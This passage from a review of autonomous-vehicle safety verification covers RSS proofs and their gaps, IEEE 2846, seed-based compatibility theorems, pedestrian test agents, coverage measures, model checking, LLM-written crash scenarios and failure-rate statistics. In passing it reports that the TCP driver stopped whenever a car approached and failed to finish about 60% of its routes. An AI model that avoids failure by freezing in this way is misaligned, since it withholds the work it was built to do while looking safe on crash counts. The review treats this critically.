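Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph" or "hill with patches of ice". Each region has its own limits on braking and its own proof. The car switches regions as conditions change, or in advance, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This makes the uncertainty easier to locate, because the only open question is whether the car is using the right region, though they concede that it may look like shuffling the uncertainty around. If the car fails to detect ice and keeps using a dry-road region, the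 proof for that region does not apply.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. If the brakes in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front one at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car stops well short of where the front car stops. Before stopping, though, the rear car gains almost 2 metres on the front one, so they would collide if the gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this. The original proof isn't wrong, because it assumed that the rear car had weaker brakes, but it doesn't cover a robotic car with excellent brakes.

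In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) objected that the proofs were done by hand, and they found no automatic tool that could even express the problem. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) partly answered this in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They proved the following-distance rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, then used a verified compiler to turn the model into Python code they could run in simulation.

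Another objection from Roohi and colleagues is harder to dismiss. RSS allows for a slow response but assumes that the car has accurate speeds for all vehicles at every moment. In the example, if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car receives its speed half a second late, the rear car still reads 20 m/s when the true speed is 16 m/s, and so underestimates the distance it needs by 9 metres. On a single lane, an engineer could probably fix this by counting the sensing delay as part of the response time, but Roohi and colleagues want a formal proof of any such fix. The controller in the KeYmaera X model uses the true speeds, so the proof for that model doesn't cover delayed sensing.

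Delays also make it harder to determine blame. RSS assigns responsibility according to what each driver did after the situation became dangerous. If two cars have slightly different information, they may calculate different times for when the danger began. Roohi and colleagues leave open whether every accident would then still have a responsible party.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, a 2025 paper on measuring responsibility, raises a different problem with blame. A driver who departs from the proper response may be helping someone, for instance by braking less than the rules require so that a lorry losing control behind has room. The fifth rule of RSS requires drivers to avoid accidents that others are about to cause, but only if they can do so without breaking the other rules.

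Some researchers also find RSS too abrupt, because it classes every situation as either safe or dangerous. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) judges whether a crash was avoidable mainly by using a model that brakes gradually, as human drivers do, and keeps RSS as a cross-check. Mobileye's own *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver assistance by replacing its braking pattern, designed for robots, with one that suits human drivers. The guarantee still applies when all road users comply.

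*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. Delay matters there because, in the 20 m/s example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 metres to the gap.

### What IEEE 2846 prescribes

A contract only works if everyone uses compatible numbers. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists what a designer has to assume about other road users in common situations, such as following another vehicle or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. According to *Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022), the designer must set limits on how hard the car ahead may brake and, at a crossing, on the pedestrian's speed, rate of turning and response time.

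The limits have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. The standard doesn't specify the numbers, and the published research offers a wide range to choose from. Studies collected by the working group put the top speed at 1.8 m/s for a walking pedestrian, 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker and 12.4 m/s for someone running. The 2 m/s cap that Pek and Althoff used in their BMW would cover only the walking pedestrian.

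A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, advises designers on finding suitable values, and a 2025 amendment adds situations and types of road user. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope and does not claim that following it makes a vehicle safe overall. The standard sets no pass mark for any situation.

As Li, Fiaschi and colleagues note, IEEE 2846 doesn't prescribe how the automated car itself should behave, and it doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other. For example, one maker could assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², while another builds a car that brakes at 10 m/s².

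### Safe with the reference car, unsafe with each other

A regulator could publish a reference vehicle instead of written rules and ask each maker to show that its car is safe with it. Approval tests already work somewhat like this, since a UN regulation requires lane-keeping systems to handle a set of scripted cut-in manoeuvres safely. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues show that the obvious version of the idea fails, because two cars can each be safe with the reference vehicle and still crash into each other.

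In a small example, every car travels at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres and takes 0.5 seconds to react. The reference car brakes at 6 m/s², car A at 8 and car B at 5. To stop, a following car needs 10 metres for its reaction plus its braking distance. It has the 20-metre gap plus the braking distance of the car in front.

| Car | Braking | Distance it needs to stop | Room it leaves the car behind |
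|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 53.3 m |
| A | 8 m/s² | 35 m | 45 m |
| B | 5 m/s² | 50 m | 60 m |

A can stop behind the reference car, since it needs 35 metres and has 53.3. The reference car can stop behind A, with 1.7 metres to spare. B can also stop behind the reference car, which can easily stop behind B. So A and B each pass, whether they follow or lead the reference car. But when B follows A, it needs 50 metres to stop and has only 45, so it hits A at about 25 km/h.

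Neither maker broke the terms of the test, which did not require A's maker to consider cars with brakes as weak as B's, or B's maker to consider cars that stop as sharply as A.

An RSS contract with a braking limit of at least 8 m/s² would prevent this crash, because B would then have to keep a gap of at least 25 metres. The example fixes the gap at 20 metres, as Li, Fiaschi and colleagues do in their study of a line of braking cars, whereas real cars set their own gaps. The conflict would still arise between two real cars if their makers had assumed different limits.

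### Which designs are future-proof

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues use three terms to describe what a better test should achieve. A *compatible set* is a collection of designs that can share the road in any number and any order, including several copies of one design, without an unacceptable outcome such as a collision. The *seed* is the compatible set, of one or more designs, that the regulator publishes as a reference. A *future-proof agent* is a design that could join any compatible set containing the seed without making that set incompatible.

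Their first theorem explains why passing with the seed is not enough. Start with the seed and one design that passes with it, and keep adding designs that fit with everything already there. When nothing more fits, the result is a maximal compatible set. Every design that passes with the seed therefore belongs to at least one maximal set. The reverse also holds, because any part of a compatible set is itself compatible. If $F_0$ is the seed, then

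$$\{\text{designs that pass with } F_0\} = \text{the union of all maximal sets containing } F_0.$$

If there is only one maximal set, all the designs that pass are safe together. If there are two, some design in one set can't be added to the other without conflicting with designs there, even though they all passed with the seed. In the example, A belongs to one maximal set and B to another. The researchers compare such sets to conventions. Cars can safely drive on either the left or the right, but a car built for one side can't safely mix with cars built for the other.

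The second theorem identifies the future-proof designs:

$$\{\text{future-proof designs}\} = \text{the intersection of all maximal sets containing } F_0.$$

Suppose a design belongs to every maximal set. Any compatible set that contains the seed can be extended to a maximal set, which already includes the design, so adding the design causes no conflict and the design is future-proof. Conversely, a future-proof design can by definition be added to every maximal set. Nothing new can be added to a maximal set, so the design must already be in it.

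Two future-proof designs are always safe together, because they belong to the same maximal sets. Their makers never have to meet or exchange software. An updated car counts as a new design, but its maker only has to check it against the seed again, if a suitable test exists.

Such a test exists for the line of braking cars. It checks for a crash and measures how much room is left after each emergency stop. When one reference car stops behind another, 10 metres remain. A new car passes if at least 10 metres remain both when the reference car stops behind it and when it stops behind the reference car. (The second requirement is looser for a car that could stop behind even the hardest-braking design possible.) Only 1.7 metres remain when the reference car stops behind A, and only 3.3 metres remain when B stops behind the reference car, so the test rejects both.

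The test is strict, because among cars with the same 0.5-second reaction time, only those that brake exactly like the reference car would pass. A car with weaker brakes could pass by reacting faster. For example, one that braked at 5.5 m/s² and reacted in 0.3 seconds would stop in 42.4 metres, slightly less than the reference car needs.

### Why a larger seed admits more designs

Each addition to the seed reduces the number of designs that are safe with the seed, but the number of future-proof designs stays the same or grows.

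A car C that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 38.6 metres to stop and leaves 48.6 metres for the car behind. With only the reference car in the seed, C is not future-proof, because B might also be on the road and needs 50 metres to stop. If the regulator adds A to the seed, B no longer passes, because it can't stop behind A. Any car that can stop behind A needs at most 45 metres, so it can also stop behind C. C also stops quickly enough to be safe behind any car that the reference car can follow, so it is future-proof with the larger seed.

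The general proof is that a larger seed fits inside fewer maximal sets, and the intersection of fewer sets is at least as large. In practice, adding to the seed commits the regulator to a more specific convention. Makers who follow another convention lose, but those who follow this one can rely on each other. If only one maximal set contains the seed, every design that passes with the seed is future-proof.

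### Robots that give way differently

The second case study of Li, Fiaschi and colleagues is about delivery robots in a simulated warehouse. The robots all plan their routes identically and differ only in when they give way. Each has a "yielding zone", a selection from eight nearby grid squares, and stops when another robot that is still working occupies one of them. Eight squares allow 256 zones, and so 256 robot designs.

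When two robots meet, they may pass each other, collide, or both give way and block each other, which is called a deadlock. To make deadlocks less likely, a robot waits only one, two or three time steps, chosen at random, and then moves to a free square beside it. The researchers ran teams of four to six robots through 360 tasks on three corridor maps. They counted a combination of designs as compatible if no robots collided and all reached their goals within a generous time limit.

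Only 38 of the 256 designs were compatible with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 give way to robots on their left, 16 to robots on their right and 4 to both. Robots that give way to the left inevitably collide with robots that give way to the right, so no compatible set contains both kinds. But even robots that give way to the same side were often incompatible. The 38 designs formed 96 maximal compatible sets, most of them pairs and none larger than five designs.

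A warehouse owner who tested each design only with copies of itself would approve all 38, and a mixed fleet would then probably fail. Deadlock matters as much as collision here, because a robot that gives way more readily may be less likely to hit anything and more likely to get stuck. (A later section covers blockages that automated cars have caused in real traffic.)

The choice of seed had a large effect. One design in the set of five belonged to six maximal sets, and when the seed contained only that design, no other design was future-proof. Adding a second design from the five left only those two future-proof, but adding a different one instead made all five future-proof.

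The researchers acknowledge that the random waiting times could change some of these results. The conflict between left-yielding and right-yielding robots doesn't depend on chance, but the exact count of 96 sets might.

### What remains unsolved

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues have no general method for choosing a seed. For the line of cars, a formula gives the future-proof designs. Most systems have no such formula, and finding the designs by computer is generally intractable. A regulator could therefore publish a seed without knowing how many designs it allows, or whether it allows any besides the seed itself.

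Tests against the seed must also record enough information. In the warehouse, the researchers recorded only whether a collision or a timeout occurred. Every design compatible with the seed produces neither, so the test can't identify the future-proof ones. Unless the seed belongs to a single maximal set, such a test has to reject every design to be safe. Recording the robots' full paths would help, but the researchers leave the design of practical tests to future work.

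"Future-proof" also applies only to a fixed list of possible designs. Suppose no car can brake harder than 8 m/s², and a car needs 44.5 metres to stop. It can then stop behind any car on the road, since even A leaves 45 metres. If a maker later brings out a car that brakes at 8.5 m/s², the reference car can still just stop behind it, so the new car passes with the seed. But the new car leaves only 43.5 metres, so the older car that needs 44.5 would hit it and is no longer future-proof. The researchers point out that adding to the seed counters this effect, though the regulator would have to keep revising the seed as technology changes.

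Human drivers may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers suggest that a seed could contain the agents already on the road, but the agents in a seed must be compatible with each other, and human drivers crash into each other every day. A regulator would have to publish a model of an idealised driver instead, and the guarantee would cover only encounters with people who drive like the model.

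## Experiments with software agents that generate tests

A regulator can test one car's software in a simulator without being able to describe every car on the road. Such testing needs no model of how the software makes decisions, so it suits vehicles that rely on machine learning. However, most simulated driving is uneventful. A simulation does not test the software if a pedestrian stays on the pavement, or steps out so late that no car could stop.

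Chance and colleagues call the car a "responder", and their test agents respond to it in turn. A simulated pedestrian who watches the car and steps out when it is near would still test braking after a software update that makes the car approach more slowly. A pedestrian scripted to step off the kerb four seconds into the run would have crossed before the slower car arrived, so the run would no longer test braking.

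### When a rule comes into play

An assertion is a logical statement that a computer can check against a record of the drive. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns rules from the Highway Code into database queries that return a pass or a fail at each time step. Some assertions must hold throughout a drive, while others concern one moment or the period just before or after it. For example, when a car crosses into a motorway exit lane, its indicator should already have been on for five seconds.

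The assertion in the pedestrian experiment is that if a pedestrian enters the car's path while the car can still avoid a collision, the car must do so. The "if" part is the precondition. A run in which every pedestrian stays on the pavement satisfies the assertion without testing the car. Testers therefore also record coverage, which here means whether the precondition ever came true.

Chance and colleagues defined the precondition as a zone 12 to 21 metres in front of the car, and counted a run as useful if a pedestrian entered it. At 9 m/s (about 20 mph), the stopping distance in the Highway Code is 12 metres, so they treated a collision with anyone who steps out closer than that as unavoidable. The zone ends at 21 metres because the car covers another 9 metres in one second.

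### Pedestrians who wait for the car

The simulated road was straight and 99 metres long, with two lanes, a pavement on each side and no other traffic. Between 1 and 20 pedestrians started at random places on the pavements and walked at 1.4 m/s. The team programmed them as BDI agents with four different behaviours and ran each setting 1,000 times. With three pedestrians, the results were:

| Behaviour | What each pedestrian does | Useful runs | Computing time for the agents | Lines of code |
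|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Moves in any direction or stands still | 42.7% | 0.09 s | 23 |
| Constrained random | Walks along the pavement, then crosses at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s | 82 |
| Proximity | Walks along the pavement, then crosses when the car is near | 85.5% | 0.37 s | 86 |
| Election | As proximity, but only the pedestrian nearest the car crosses | 71.7% | 0.49 s | 235 |

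Proximity did better than election because several pedestrians could step out in the same run. The team also tried election because a crowd stepping out together is less realistic. With one pedestrian, both directed behaviours produced more than twice as many useful runs as random movement. The advantage shrank as the number of pedestrians grew, because when many people walk at random, someone is usually in the right place.

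The directed pedestrians needed four to five times as much computing. If a failed run takes about as much computing as a successful one, random pedestrians used roughly 0.2 seconds of computing per useful test and proximity pedestrians 0.4, so random movement was more efficient by this measure. But the agents account for only a small part of the computing in a realistic simulation. In the experiments with the driving simulator CARLA described below, one run took 5 to 10 minutes, so halving the number of runs would save far more time than the agents' extra computing would add.

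Chance and colleagues also scored how naturally the pedestrians behaved, mainly by deducting points for each second spent in the road. In larger groups, directed pedestrians scored better than random ones, because the random ones wandered in the traffic lane. However, the score has no penalty for stepping out in front of a moving car, even though few people do this on purpose.

The main limit of the experiment is that the car only drove straight ahead at constant speed, and the team did not judge its response. The percentages therefore measure how well the pedestrians generate tests and are not evidence about any vehicle's safety.

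The experiment also did not test the main argument for agents. Watching the car should matter most when the car slows down or swerves, and the car in this experiment did neither. When the car's motion is known in advance, an engineer can calculate when each pedestrian should set off, and a fixed script could do as well as the proximity rule.

### Pedestrians that learn or plan ahead

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, used a similar 99-metre road and added two more sophisticated pedestrians. One uses Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The other uses model predictive control. At every step it forecasts what will happen next and chooses the path that minimises

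$$w_1\int_0^T \lVert P(t)-C(t)\rVert\,dt \;+\; w_2\int_0^T \mathbb{1}[P(t)\in R]\,dt \;+\; w_3\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\rVert>\epsilon\big].$$

Here $P$ and $C$ are the positions of the pedestrian and the car, $R$ is the road, $\theta_i$ is the pedestrian's direction at step $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car, the second discourages lingering in the road, and the third discourages zigzagging. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ balance the three terms. The formula rewards being close to the car rather than entering the zone where a collision is avoidable, so a pedestrian who steps out too late for the car to avoid a collision can also score well.

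With one pedestrian, 3.8% of tests were useful under random movement, compared with 16.0% under Q-learning and 14.1% under predictive control. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8%, 40.2% and 37.0%. Predictive control took about twice as much computing as Q-learning.

The simple proximity rule did nearly as well, with 11.2% for one pedestrian and 38.6% for five. Each figure comes from five runs of 100 tests. If the tests were independent, Q-learning's lead of 1.6 percentage points with five pedestrians could easily be due to chance. Its lead with one pedestrian is more likely to be real. When a tester can put several pedestrians on the road, learning therefore seems to add little to a rule that makes them cross when the car is near.

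The rates are also much lower than in the earlier experiment, where three random pedestrians produced a useful test 42.7% of the time. Directed pedestrians had an advantage in both experiments, but the percentages depend on the set-up. Franco-Vivo did not judge the car's response either.

### What coverage counts

Franco-Vivo measured situation coverage as well as useful tests. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed this measure in *Situation coverage* (2015) to find gaps that ordinary software testing misses. For example, if a robot's software has no code for snow, a test set can run every line of the code without including any snow. Their method is to list the situations a robot could meet, such as types of road, weather and road user, and measure how many the tests include. A tester might require the car to meet each of four types of road user at each of 15 junction shapes, which makes 60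 tests.

In Franco-Vivo's experiment, random pedestrians scored very high on situation coverage and far above the rest on a similar measure of the variety of their actions. One reason is that erratic movement produces something different in almost every run. The other is that each test ended as soon as a pedestrian entered the zone, so pedestrians that succeeded quickly generated fewer situations and could score lower on coverage.

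This kind of coverage measures variety, whether or not the variety is worth testing. Franco-Vivo interpreted the random pedestrians' high coverage as a sign of unrealistic behaviour, but the higher coverage of learning and planning pedestrians in groups of five as a sign of realism. Coverage alone cannot support both conclusions, so the judgement must have come from watching how the pedestrians moved.

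Alexander and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that a patchwork of easy tests, each including one item on the list, could "trick" the measure. Coverage also assumes that a car will behave the same way in situations that the list does not distinguish. A car that stops for one cyclist at a T-junction may miss another who has the low sun behind them, but a list without a separate entry for low sun would count both situations as the same.

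Two studies reached different results on whether steering tests towards uncovered situations finds more faults than selecting situations at random. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) planted three faults in a simulated car's camera-based braking and tested it at a junction. One fault raised the software's confidence threshold for reporting a car ahead from 0.70 to 0.80. Random selection revealed more failures, although they had expected systematic coverage to do better on subtle faults like this one. In an earlier case study, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, coverage had a very slight advantage.

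These experiments are small and use simple cars, so they aren't conclusive, but they give no reason to think a high coverage score means the tests have found most of the faults. Coverage is more convincing as a way to spot gaps in a test set, such as a lack of night driving.

Newer measures are meant to count things that matter more. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines road conditions, interactions between road users, the level of risk and the type of failure, and also records whether each outcome is valid as test evidence. Even so, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the field still has no coverage criteria to guide the selection of tests for autonomous vehicles. That sounds too strong given how many measures exist, but it is fair if it means that nobody has shown what score is high enough.

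### Situations chosen by a model checker

A tester can first list the situations to test and then use a model checker to work out how to reach them, rather than relying on agents to encounter them by chance. VIVAS, a framework first built for space systems, works this way. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta applied it to motorway driving in CARLA.

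Their model has three cars on a three-lane road. The ego vehicle stays in the middle lane, and the other two can speed up, brake and change lanes within physical limits. A 3×3 grid centred on the ego vehicle describes where the others are, such as "ahead on the left". An abstract scenario is a pair of arrangements on this grid, one after the other. To find a way of producing it, VIVAS gives the model checker a claim that the scenario is impossible:

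$$\neg\,\mathsf{F}\big(c_1 = A_1 \wedge c_2 = A_2 \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}(c_1 = B_1 \wedge c_2 = B_2)\big)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the grid cells of the two other cars, $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some point" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "from the next step on". The checker's counterexample describes second by second how the cars reach cells $A_1$ and $A_2$ and later $B_1$ and $B_2$. VIVAS translates it into driving instructions for the simulator.

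Two cars, each with eight available cells at two moments, give 4,096 combinations. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of them, and the model checker found a way to produce every one. They ran each combination in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, which made 1,728 simulations for each of four AI drivers. All four drivers were among the leading entries in a public CARLA competition. These drivers travel at no more than 5 m/s, which is very slow for a motorway.

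| AI driver | Runs with a crash into a car in front | Runs that did not reach the goal | Scenarios reproduced, out of 144 | Reproduced scenarios with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 90 | 32 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 86 | 24 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 35 | 5 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 64 | 1 |

TCP had by far the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane. In about 60% of its runs, it never completed the 200-metre route. Goyal and colleagues found this because they checked whether it reached its goal, a liveness property, as well as whether it crashed.

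VIVAS did not reproduce all 144 scenarios with any driver, even though each was possible in the model. In the simulator, the other cars follow fixed instructions, such as driving 2.6 metres at 3 m/s and then changing lane. The AI drivers' speed varied by up to 1 m/s, so the ego vehicle could be ahead of or behind its expected position when another car reached its planned place. The responder problem recurs here, because the cars in the model take account of one another but the scripted cars in the simulator do not. Goyal and colleagues would like the scripted cars to react to the ego vehicle, but CARLA's scenario tool lacked the commands for this.

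The scripts probably also caused some of the crashes. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, 160 happened when the other cars started 4 metres behind it and so cut in more closely. In one recorded example, a car changing lane from the right hit Interfuser, which braked only after the impact. Most human drivers would have checked the lane before moving over. The model excludes crashes, so a careful driver could avoid crashing in each scenario as planned, but nobody checked whether this was also true in the simulation. An engineer would have to examine each crash before calling it a fault in the AI driver.

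### Tests written by language models

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) had language models write the instructions for two cars that try to make the ego vehicle crash. This method also uses a grid of nine cells centred on the ego vehicle. For each 10 seconds of a one-minute run, the model gives each attacking car a speed and a cell to head for. These target cells move with the ego vehicle, so the attackers don't lose it when it slows down, which could happen to the cars in VIVAS.

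A small model, GPT-5 nano, writes scenarios in batches of ten, using the results of each batch to write the next. If the results stop improving, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, suggests changes, such as having one car block the side while the other cuts in.

Over about 9,000 scenarios on a CARLA motorway, 90.8% ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, which evolves scenarios with a genetic algorithm, and 64.0% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. However, PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving, averaging 179 against 136. None of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the other cars' behaviour was chosen to cause a crash.

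Many of the collisions would not count as useful tests by the standard of Chance and colleagues, who discarded cases that no car could avoid. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. At a target speed of 60 mph, 39.8% of the collisions met this test, and at 48 mph, 80.3% did. Part of the difference is due to stopping distance, since by their formula a car needs 57 metres to stop from 60 mph and only 37 from 48 mph. The formula also allows no reaction time, so only a driver who braked instantly could have avoided some of the "avoidable" collisions.

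When only avoidable collisions are counted, the system produced 37 useful tests per 100 scenarios at the higher speed and 73 at the lower. PAFOT produced about 24 at both speeds, and ChatScene produced 12 at the higher speed and 59 at the lower. This is a clear improvement, but the experiments used a single map with two attacking cars, and Ghazal and colleagues do not report what the language models cost to run.

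The evidence that the stronger model's advice helped is weaker. At 60 mph, scenarios written with its guidance accounted for 77% of the collisions, but they also made up 78% of the scenarios. They ended in a collision slightly less often than those written without guidance (90.8% against 92.6%). The comparison is not fair, because the stronger model was used only when the search was going badly, but these figures do not show that its advice helped.

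In Teach-to-Crash, the language models write the whole scenario before it starts. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls individual road users during the run. Each road user has a role, such as a pedestrian running across the road to catch a bus. Every two seconds the model receives a description of the scene and chooses what that road user does next, and the simulator turns the choice into physically plausible movement. In ten types of scenario where a program could check the outcome, the road users carried out their intended behaviour 88.9% of the time.

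A full evaluation with live agents took 15.1 hours on eight graphics processors. For their main collision tests, Gu and colleagues therefore recorded the pedestrians' movements once and replayed them for every driving system, which cut the time to 1.5 hours. However, a replayed pedestrian follows the same path whether or not the car brakes. Even the best system scored only 0.774 out of 1 for safety.

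## Estimating how often a vehicle fails

A test built to cause crashes can show that a car is capable of crashing, but the number of crashes depends on how hard the testers tried to cause them. A single crash is enough for a developer fixing a fault, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the car on public roads also needs to know how often such a crash would happen.

### Miles without a death

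The simplest way to estimate how often a vehicle fails is to drive it and count the failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

Let $F$ be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of a mile without a death is then $R = 1 - F$. If every mile is equally risky and independent of the others, the chance of $n$ miles without a death is $R^n$. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the benchmark is $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than this, its record must be one that a fleet at the benchmark would achieve by luck only 5% of the time:

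$$R^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. That assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because the estimate would need about 96 deaths.

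Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up faster. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the mileage figures of RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, because the derivation above doesn't use that approximation. It also does little to weaken RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement, because a fleet that safe would still have about 44 deaths over that distance.

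The formula applies to simulated tests too. Autoware completed 150 simulated crosswalk runs without a collision. Even if those runs were independent and typical of crosswalks, they would show only that it fails less than 2% of the time. Showing that failures are as rare as one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a collision.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing reduces the work by looking for the most likely failures. Lee (2018) argues in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that developers can't eliminate every failure in traffic, so they need to know which ones are most likely as well as whether any can occur.

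Hand-written test agents follow a rule that someone chose in advance. In adaptive stress testing, a search program instead controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as pedestrian movements and sensor errors. It chooses these values at each time step, and a reward function gives more unusual choices larger penalties. A run that ends without a collision also receives a very large penalty, which increases with the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The run with the best score is therefore the least unusual sequence of events that ends in a collision.

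In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. In one of their three set-ups, the most likely failure involved a pedestrian who kept walking. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it braked too late. This is a fault in the car, and the suggested fix is to make it look beyond the kerb. In the other two set-ups, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the team blamed the pedestrian.

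Koren and colleagues compared tree search, which tries out branching sequences of choices, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to make choices that score well. Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions in all three set-ups. They say it also needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their results support this in only two set-ups. For the pedestrian who kept walking, reinforcement learning took 800,000 steps, which is 43% of the 1.85 million reported for tree search. The tree-search figure is itself the average for a single search, about 18,500 steps, multiplied by 100 to allow for repeats.

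What counts as most likely depends on the probabilities that a model assigns to pedestrians' behaviour. The team assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, and chose how much they deviate from it. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* that many simulators provide no such probabilities, so they fitted a model of sensor errors to data from simulated runs.

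A failure rate depends on every path to failure, so finding the most likely path is not enough to estimate it, even with a perfect model. A crash with one fairly likely path may be rarer overall than a crash with a thousand less likely paths.

### Correcting for dangerous traffic

Importance sampling estimates how often a vehicle fails. Testers make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then give each resulting failure less weight to correct for this.

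Suppose that aggressive cut-ins occur in 1 of 10,000 encounters on the road, and that testers simulate them in 1 of 10. Cut-ins are then 1,000 times too common, so each failure during one counts for one thousandth. If 10,000 runs produce 50 failures, all during cut-ins, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{10{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-6},$$

or 5 failures per million encounters. A direct calculation gives the same answer. About 1,000 of the runs contained a cut-in, and the car failed in 5% of those. On the road, 5% of 1 in 10,000 is 5 per million. With ordinary traffic, the testers would have needed about 10 million runs to see 50 failures.

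The result depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000. If such cut-ins are really ten times as common, each failure should have counted for one hundredth, and the estimate is ten times too low. Doing enough runs to record 5,000 failures instead of 50 would reduce the margin of error from about ±28% to about ±3%, but it would not reveal or correct the mistake. The collision probabilities that PRISM calculated for the car-park vehicle also depended on assumed inputs.

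In a real simulation, the other vehicles make many choices during a run, and the weight of the run is a product over all of them:

$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do next. $P$ is the probability of that action in ordinary traffic, and $q$ is its probability in the altered traffic.

### Traffic agents trained by dense reinforcement learning

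The hard part is deciding how to alter the traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this decision in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023).

Every tenth of a second, models built from recorded driving in Michigan give each simulated vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side. A separate formula identifies the vehicle and the manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. The network learns only what probability to give that manoeuvre at that moment. All the other vehicles continue to follow the models built from the recordings.

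Crashes are so rare that almost none of the training data carries information about them. "Dense" training therefore discards every time step at which the other vehicles' choices could hardly affect the chance of a crash. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. In a related experiment on generating crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version did. The reward penalises crashes with large weights, so the network learns to produce many crashes with small weights, and no single crash dominates the estimate.

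In the altered traffic, the test car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 runs of 400 metres. After weighting, this rate agreed with the rate in unaltered simulated traffic, which was 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs. The check is fairly rough because, at that rate, the 234 million simulated runs of unaltered traffic would contain only about 37 crashes, too few to detect a bias of 20%.

To estimate the rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in unaltered traffic. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout and smaller, about 940 times, for highway trips of 25 kilometres. These figures exclude the computation for training, for which the team used 500 processor cores. The team also estimated the rate accurately for a second driving system, using the same trained traffic without retraining.

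The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban test track at Mcity, both in Michigan. The other vehicles were simulated. Reaching the same 30% precision took 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 on the urban track, compared with more than 20 million at each site in unaltered traffic.

This is the source of the paper's largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times. But to keep the number of laps manageable, the team replaced the traffic models built from recorded driving with simpler ones, so the estimated crash rates apply to that simplified traffic. The car also received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover its ability to detect vehicles with its sensors.

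### What has changed since 2023

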